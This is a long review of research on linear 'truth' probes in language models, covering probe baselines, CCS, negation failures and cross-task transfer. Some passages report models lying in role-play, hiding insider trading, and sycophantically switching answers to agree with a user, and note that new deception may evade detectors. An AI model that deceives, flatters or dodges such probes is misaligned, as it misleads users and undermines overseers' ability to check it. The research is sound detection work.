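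He also tested the basic sparse probing method on artificial activations with known features. Scores were generally higher when the autoencoder's units matched the true features more closely, but they levelled off early. With 16 units per probe, almost all the trained autoencoders exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, even though the average similarity between their units and the true features varied from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders.

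More seriously, Chanin reports that Korznikov and others (2026) found that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes probes on 20 randomly chosen active units and on the full activation, both of which are useful checks. Plain neurons are another sensible baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare them with learned dictionaries on the 113 tasks and conclude that many features of transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, are "neurons in disguise".

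Kantamneni and colleagues raise the possibility that even a perfect dictionary would improve probes only slightly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers some evidence from artificial data, where a perfect dictionary would detect every feature without error, giving an F1 of 1. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, while linear probes on the raw activations reached 0.974. The autoencoder's shortfall therefore comes from failing to recover features that were present in the data, but even a perfect dictionary would have beaten the linear probes by only 0.026. Those probes were trained on well over a million labelled activations, so a perfect dictionary might help much more when labels are scarce.

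## What is the evidence that models represent truth as a direction?

If a model computes whether a statement is true and stores the result along one direction, whatever the topic, a linear probe could flag falsehoods that people can't check. Most of the evidence for such a truth direction comes from work done between 2022 and 2024. Researchers found that probes could separate true statements from false ones, that a direction found on one topic often worked on others, and that moving activations along it changed whether a model classified a statement as true or false.

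### Labelled statements on six topics

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect models to represent whether a statement is true. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to add that this is an old misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it may move on to the other planets. A model that can tell true sentences from false ones will therefore predict the next words better.

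Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of the statements from tables, making false ones by substituting a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became false when they replaced 1 with 34. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B, trained a small neural network, not a linear probe, on the activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA-2 at the best layer. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on sentence embeddings from the much smaller BERT, so general features of the wording were little help. For LLaMA-2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

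The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, scoring 56% to 64% depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of them as true, although only 48.6% were. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest reached 71% at the best layer.

Despite the title, no experiment gave a model a reason to lie, so the results concern false statements in general. Marks and Tegmark also point out that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not".

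### A direction found without labels

People can only label statements they can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-no question, they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded an activation for each. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. They then trained a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of this loss over all the questions:

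L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence and is 0 when at least one of the probabilities is 0. The loss needs both terms because a probe could minimize the first alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, or the second alone by giving every text a probability of 0. The sum of the two terms is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for the pair (0, 0). A sensible pair such as (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the loss reaches 0 only when one answer gets 1 and the other gets 0.

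A probe that labels every answer incorrectly also has a loss of 0. Burns and colleagues therefore measured each probe's accuracy with its labels as given and with them swapped, and kept the higher figure. This overstates the accuracy of probes that perform close to chance.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers corrected for a model's preference for one of the answers. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. Directions also transferred between quite different tasks. Those found on Amazon reviews, where the task is to judge whether a review is positive, averaged 71.8% across the datasets.

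In one experiment, a probe stayed accurate while the model's answers got worse. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have been caused by the unfamiliar format rather than the falsehoods.

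CCS has held up less well than the general idea of a truth direction. Any feature that takes opposite values on the two answers will satisfy its loss, whether or not that feature tracks truth. For instance, if every question came with somebody's opinion, a probe could satisfy the loss by tracking which answer agrees with that opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the answers, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) is another critical follow-up.

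### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark went back to labelled data, which they designed to test whether different kinds of statement share one truth direction. Besides the statements about cities, they wrote translations of Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" is false) and comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They also made variants by adding "not", replacing "larger" with "smaller", and joining pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They kept the statements easy because they wanted to study how models represent truth, not how much the models know. They also tested on three datasets from other researchers, which were more varied.

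"The Geometry of Truth" first plotted the activations along their top two principal components, computed without the labels. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the true and false statements within a dataset formed visibly separate groups, partly because statements with the same template and topic differ in little else. The main axis for the cities dataset also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, which is more impressive.

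The axes sometimes differed between types of statement. In the 13B model, the axes for "larger" and "smaller" statements pointed in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they pointed in the same direction. Within the 13B model, the axes for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then roughly at right angles, and finally aligned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also finds that probes from early layers classify negated facts backwards and that probes from middle layers no longer do.

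Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers and small models represent something simpler than truth, such as a close association between two names. Beijing and China are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. A probe trained only on sentences like the first may learn the association instead of truth. When the training data includes both kinds, the association no longer predicts truth, and training this way improved transfer to other datasets.

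In the most striking case of transfer, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and the probes classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy in both larger models. This held for logistic regression, the difference of means and CCS. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares well-known probe results with predictions from the input text alone. Wording is unlikely to explain the transfer from numbers to Spanish, because the two datasets share hardly any words.

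A better alternative explanation is that the probes detect likely text, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 passages without factual claims, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to separate the two kinds of ending did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and the probability assigned by the 70B model have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. For example, the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability is −0.89 for negated translations, yet training truth probes on city statements and their negations made them better at classifying these sentences. Likelihood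 therefore can't fully explain the truth probes' results in this experiment, though probes trained on other data can still detect likelihood instead of truth.

The control doesn't rule out other explanations. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using simple, uncontroversial statements, and that they studied only one family of models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model recalls the relevant knowledge, not whether its output is true.

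### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. Their prompt contained two Spanish translations labelled true or false, followed by a third for the model to label. While the model processed the third translation, they added a probe's direction to the activations at that translation's last word and closing punctuation, in the layers they had identified in earlier copying experiments. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the probe's output from its value for an average false statement to its value for an average true one.

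The outcome is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose it averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.3. The intervention has closed 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 of the gap. A share of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. The table gives this share for false statements.

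| Texts used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

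A direction computed from statements about cities changed whether the model treated Spanish translations as true or false, which is good evidence that the model uses something the probes detect. Again, a probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its causal effect. Logistic regression and the difference of means classified the translations about equally well, but the difference of means usually had a much larger causal effect, especially in the 13B model. Adding "smaller" statements to the training data made the number probes more accurate on the translations but reduced the causal effect of their directions in the 13B model.

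The last row is a problem for the interpretation, because the difference of means between likely and unlikely text moved the verdict almost as much as the truth directions did, although it was a bad truth probe. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. Part of the reason may be that they tested the interventions on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. The result is clearer when the intervention pushes the 70B model's verdict on true statements from true to false. In that test, the likelihood direction closed only 0.27 of the gap, compared with 0.89 to 1.03 for the truth directions found with the same method. Repeating the test on negated translations would separate truth from likelihood much better.

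### How training could produce a truth signal

A language model learns to predict text without truth labels, so it is not obvious why it would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it does so because false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

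In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled as false about 2.1% of the events they were certain about. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as if the labels were independent. This is weaker support than it seems, because such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that nobody resigned, the resignation is labelled false even though the article states nothing false.

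Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which each text has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If a model has memorised the facts, inferring from the first pair which kind of text it has been given lowers its loss on the last word by up to H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits. This maximum is 1 bit if half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

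A transformer with a single layer can exploit this when it reads a pair such as "France, Paris". Attention combines what the weights store about each word. "France" contributes Paris minus France, and "Paris" contributes France minus Paris, so the contributions cancel. For "France, Rome", they don't cancel, and the resulting vector is longer. The model then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales every vector to the same length. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for every pair, and the vectors have length 1.5 for true pairs and 3 for false ones. Dividing by the length makes that coordinate 0.67 for true pairs and 0.33 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate them at this position without the normalisation. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair than after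 a false one.

One such model, trained with ρ = 0.99, memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers with MLPs showed the same two phases when trained on simple English facts.

The artificial language is much simpler than real text. It has one kind of fact, its errors are completely random, and the first pair always shows whether the second will be true. The true attribute is also defined as the one that usually follows a subject. Under that definition, a model trained on widely repeated misconceptions would represent them as true, which is another reason to suspect that "truth" directions partly track what most texts say.

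Real models match the proposal only in part. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a factual statement was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements tended to make the correct ending more probable again. In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a probe for whether the preceding statements were true improved from an AUROC of 0.38 before training to 0.83 at the end, but gradually and while the model was still memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the signal in that model. They offer their mechanism as one possible route, which is all the experiments support.

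### When the probe and the answer disagree

Instead of training a probe, a researcher can ask the model whether a statement is true, but this worked badly in early studies. OPT classified only 54% of Azaria and Mitchell's statements correctly, even with labelled examples in the prompt. Such a low score doesn't by itself show that the model contains the right answer but outputs a different one.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at the disagreements more closely in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with those from a linear probe on the model's last layer. The table shows the accuracy of both sets of probabilities, and of a weighted average of the two, for GPT-J.

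| Questions | Asking | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions from web searches (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In many disagreements between the probe and the model, at least one had low confidence. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90%, while the probe gives the right one 55%. The probe counts as correct, but this is little evidence of hidden knowledge. Liu and colleagues call this case confabulation by the model. They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

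The model and the probe also did well on different questions, which is why combining them helped in four of the six cases. If the model's answers were only a distorted version of what the probe reads, combining them with the probe would not have helped.

The disagreements closest to lying are those in which the probe was confidently right and the model was confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call these "deception", in quotation marks because they don't show any intention to mislead. Only CREAK had a substantial number of them, and the probes made many errors there too. Both models' answers to CREAK were close to guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment, and they believe a better prompt could change the results.

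The comparison also favours probes because they are trained on labelled examples and the model is given none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers scored higher than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lower by 1.7 on BoolQ.

Azaria and Mitchell add reasons why a model might write a sentence that can later be identified as false from its activations. The model generates one token at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. A single wrong ending can also be more probable than any one of many correct endings, and random sampling sometimes picks an improbable word. In such cases, the activations may show signs of falsehood only after the model has written the words.

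Asking a model directly may also work better in newer models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, establishes what a model believes by asking it related questions and checking whether the answers agree. Larger models pass these checks more often, so direct questioning is a stronger alternative to probes than it was for GPT-J, at least when the model has no incentive to mislead.

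## Does a truth probe trained on one kind of statement work on another?

Truth probes frequently fail on kinds of statement they weren't trained on, sometimes after a change as small as adding the word "not". This matters because a probe would be most useful on statements that nobody can label, and these will often differ from its training data. Researchers disagree about whether probes fail because models have no general representation of truth or because training on narrow data doesn't isolate it.

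### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network classifiers for the 60-layer model LLaMA-30B. They trained each network on affirmative statements about several topics, then tested it on a topic left out of its training data and on negated statements about that topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over layers 52, 56 and 60.

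| Test statements | Training without negations | Training with some negations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | |
| Negated statements about companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A network that ignored "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong whenever it was right about the original. The networks' actual accuracy was between that and chance, so they reacted to "not" but in the wrong way. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the networks had learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

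For the last column, the researchers added affirmative statements about the test topic and negated statements about the other topic. The networks still did poorly. But for the test on scientific facts, the training data contained only 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so the networks could almost ignore negation and still do well in training.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method that needs no labels, on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the minimum because the method keeps the better of two labellings. In the last layer, one probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. This happened even though the method subtracts each group's average activation,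 which would largely have prevented it in a linear probe by giving both groups the same average score. These probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can pick up other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann say the variants they tried were no more accurate, so the low accuracy probably doesn't depend on the hidden layer, though the reason for the low accuracy may.

### Two directions

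Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They took statements on six topics, wrote a negated version of each, and approximated every activation a in LLaMA-3-8B as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that topic and sentence type. The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

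An example with four points shows what goes wrong. In this example, μ is zero, and t_G and t_P are unit vectors along the two axes of a plane.

| Statement | Position | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

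A difference of means computed from the two affirmative statements points along (1, 1), which mixes t_G and t_P equally. It separates those two statements but gives both negated ones a score of 0. The difference of means computed from all four statements points along (1, 0), which is t_G, and classifies all of them correctly. In the affirmative statements, t_P tracks truth as well as t_G does, so those statements alone give no evidence that t_P is the wrong direction to use.

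If t_G and t_P are at right angles, whether the affirmative-only probe works on negated statements depends on which direction is longer. The probe gives a true negated statement the score |t_G|² − |t_P|² and a false one the negative of that score. It therefore transfers if t_G is longer, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and classifies negated statements backwards if t_P is longer.

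Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics they had not used to fit them. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts. When they added German translations and statements with "and" or "or", they did not need a third direction, and t_G still separated true statements from false ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

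Their classifier combines t_G with a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, because the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. It was 93.9% accurate on new topics, but plain logistic regression trained on the same balanced data reached 94.6%. Most of the improvement on negation therefore comes from training on enough negated statements, and the equation explains why.

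The classifier had a clearer advantage on answers that LLaMA-3-8B gave in role-play, for instance as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Although trained only on simple facts, it distinguished 49 lies from 55 honest answers with 94% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for a difference of means and 79% for logistic regression. However, Bürger sorted the answers by hand, and the test left out the ambiguous ones. The prompts that gave the model a reason to lie also differed from the others, so the classifier may have partly detected differences between the prompts.

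Bürger and colleagues then removed both directions from the activations. A new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics, so some features seem to track truth for only one topic.

### Which layer the probe reads

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeats the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements. Probes from the middle layers, also trained only on affirmative statements, transferred well to negated ones.

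The relative strength of the two directions changes in the same way. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. Since these shares are roughly proportional to |t_P|² and |t_G|², the four-point sketch predicts inverted scores at layer 7, near-chance performance at layer 12, and transfer in later layers.

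The study therefore treats the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. A researcher who picked the earliest layer with a near-perfect score would get one of the worst probes for negation.

This doesn't account for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers near the end of their model. Their probes were nonlinear networks, the model was older, and they took activations at the last word instead of the full stop. They found in early tests that the choice of token had little effect, but it is still unclear which of these differences mattered.

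### Statements that take more steps to check

The same study varied how much work it takes to check a statement. The easiest statements gave the location of one city, and harder ones said how many of five listed cities were in a given country. It also used sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and sums with two or three.

At layer 25, probes trained on statements about single cities worked on negated statements and on pairs of cities joined by "and", but did much worse on statements that involve counting. Training on the slightly harder task of counts over two cities, which a model can check without really counting, did not help. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five cities. A probe trained on counts over five reached 0.82, so the activations contained at least some information about whether these statements were true.

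Probes trained on one-operation sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, but did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. In this experiment, the number of steps mattered more than the change of subject from numbers to geography. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, probes trained on two-operation sums also reached 0.96 on the city statements, but probes still did not work on the harder tasks.

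The harder statements are also longer, and the study did not check how well the models could judge them when asked. A model of this size may not have worked out a three-step sum by the time it reaches the full stop. If it hasn't, there is no judgement of true or false for a probe to detect, and the probe's failure is weak evidence about whether such judgements share a direction.

### The dispute over tasks

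Much of the evidence against a general truth direction comes from a different kind of experiment, in which the model answers questions and the probe predicts whether its answer is correct. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, did this with Qwen 2.5 7B and seven sets of questions on general knowledge, biology and maths. They labelled each answer by having another language model compare it with a reference answer, and fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the answer's final token.

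Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and maths. The researchers compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. The most similar pair, with a similarity above 0.7, also transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

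"Orthogonal" is too strong here. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far more similar than expected by chance. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, and most pairs shared fewer than 15% of their coordinates. This is weaker evidence, because a sparse probe's selection among correlated coordinates is rather arbitrary, as Cavus and colleagues found with neurons.

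A probe trained on six tasks still did poorly on the seventh, and so did a more complex classifier that could route inputs among 16 small networks. Azizian and colleagues also looked for the weighted combination of the other six probes' directions that best fitted the seventh task. This combination did worse than a probe trained on that task without the restriction, so part of the seventh task's direction lay outside the space that the other six span.

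This failure makes probes less useful for filtering out wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. Without correction, it accepted 34% on average, and far more on some tasks. Setting the threshold cautiously cut the average to 9%, but it also cut the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on four Mistral and Llama models and ten datasets, and similarly concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. The probes detected correctness best when applied to the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, moving the probe there from the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. But even these probes transferred only between tasks that need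 similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

Other studies found better transfer. In a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Azizian and colleagues trained on only six tasks, which may have been too few. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether truth directions stay consistent under simple logical changes to a statement, and whether they carry over to exam and trivia questions. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, transfer was strong for the logical changes and weaker for the questions, possibly because the questions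 take more steps to answer.

The two kinds of experiment also require a probe to detect different things. Whether a statement about Paris is true doesn't depend on the model, and the model's activations probably encode the answer. When a model gets a maths problem wrong, its activations may not contain a better answer, in which case a probe can only pick up signs of difficulty or doubt. These signs could easily differ between maths and trivia even if the model represented the truth of statements in one way. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same failure to transfer in a direction that predicted correct answers about facts but was nearly useless on maths problems.

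### Why failed transfer does not settle it

A probe can fail to transfer even if a general truth direction exists. Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first tracks truth in two tasks, A and B, the second only in A, and the third only in B. In task A, true statements average (1, 3, 0) and false ones (−1, −3, 0). In task B, they average (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, −3). Each coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

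The difference of means for task A points along (1, 3, 0), and the one for task B points along (1, 0, 3). They are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.1. The probe from task A is almost perfect on A but has an AUROC of only 0.67 on B, even though the first coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.92 on both tasks. The probe's largest weight is on the second coordinate, which was the stronger signal in its training data but is noise in task B.

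Training a probe on both tasks together doesn't show whether they share a direction, because the probe can do well on both even if they don't. Here the joint probe points along (1, 1.5, 1.5) and has an AUROC above 0.999 on each task. If we delete the first coordinate, the only one the tasks share, a joint probe still reaches 0.999 by adding two unrelated directions.

The same ambiguity affects a result from Azizian and colleagues, whose probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well on each task as a probe trained on that task alone. Adding up the seven separate probes worked about equally well. They take these results as further evidence of orthogonality, because overlapping directions should have interfered with one another. Ying and colleagues take a similar result as evidence that general directions exist. Both can be right, because one group uses "general" for a feature that the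 tasks share and the other for any direction that classifies all of them. Training on many tasks and testing on a held-out task is a better test for a shared feature, because a feature specific to a training task wouldn't help on the held-out one. The study with more than 40 datasets is therefore stronger evidence than a probe trained on all the tasks.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

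Ying and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work across all domains to ones that work in a single domain. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with true and false claims of five types:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
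- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is or is not wrong.

A logistic regression trained on the average activation over the claim transferred well between all five types of claim. For example, a probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. The probes also worked on some existing tests in which a model lies to reach a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

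These results may slightly overstate how well probes transfer between types of statement. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for every type except ethics, and it made the false ones by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". The word is therefore probably more common in false claims, so a probe could do somewhat better on each of those four types by detecting it. This can't be the main explanation for the results, because most of the alterations shown swap a name or a number instead.

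The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. For the first, on sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and maths, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. In 8.5% of cases the model switched from its own answer to the user's. The researchers paired each of these cases with one in which the same user favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, but it contradicts its original answer only in the first.

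Calling this a lie assumes that the model still takes its first answer to be correct. The model may instead have changed its judgment because a supposed professor of physics disagreed, in which case a truth probe should not react. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or only those it had answered with more than 50% confidence. This makes pure guessing a less likely explanation, but the model may still have deferred to the expert.

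For the second dataset, Ying and colleagues put true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so they label the true statements as lies. This unusual use of "lies" separates two things that a probe might track. A probe for literal truth should get an AUROC near 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for honesty toward the user should get one near 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it had learned something that partly reverses literal truth.

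When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. But this probe must score true statements high in most datasets and low after the instruction to be dishonest, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. They also tested it only on domains it had been trained on. For a kind of lie missing from the training data, the near-chance scores on the two unusual datasets are the better guide to how well a probe will work, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade broadly trained detectors.

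### A better measure of similarity

The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate the same importance, although activations hardly vary along most directions. In these experiments, the activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality of fewer than 100. Two probes can differ a lot along directions where nothing happens and still give almost identical scores. Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes w_A and w_B by the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights directions by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

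cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Two probes can have strongly correlated scores even when their ordinary cosine is close to −1. Suppose the probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, but the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The second coordinate barely changes from one text to the next, so the first accounts for almost all the variation in both probes' scores.

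The weighted cosine predicted a probe's AUROC on new data with an R² of 0.98 across pairs of datasets, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is a good reason not to infer much from small cosines, including those Azizian and colleagues report.

The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The numerator of its formula is the covariance of those scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with that one will also classify the domain well. Training that probe requires labelled examples from the test domain, which could be used to measure transfer directly, so the measure is better at explaining failures than at predicting them.

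### The effect of post-training

Sycophantic lying was easier to detect before post-training, which turns a model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model of Llama-3.3-70B's family and 0.62 in the chat model. For the 8B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The probes in this comparison used a stronger penalty on large weights, which may be why the chat figures are slightly above 0.55. The directions were also more similar in the base models.

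Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is only a correlation, and in the two Qwen models they tested, the change appeared only with the stronger penalty. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector.

### Erasing and adding directions

Ying and colleagues removed truth directions in stages to show that directions of different generality coexist. They first applied Elazar and colleagues' method of repeated probing and erasure to all domains together, which gave five mutually orthogonal directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, and the other four also worked across domains. They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate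 on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

The experiment makes it hard to argue that there is exactly one truth direction, or that each domain has only its own. But these directions may not all represent truth. For instance, one that works only for fictional claims might detect whether two names come from the same story.

In a second experiment, the researchers erased all the linearly readable information about one truth type and retrained probes on the others. Each new probe was still perfect on its own type but transferred to only some of the others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training type. Some directions are therefore shared by several truth types but not all.

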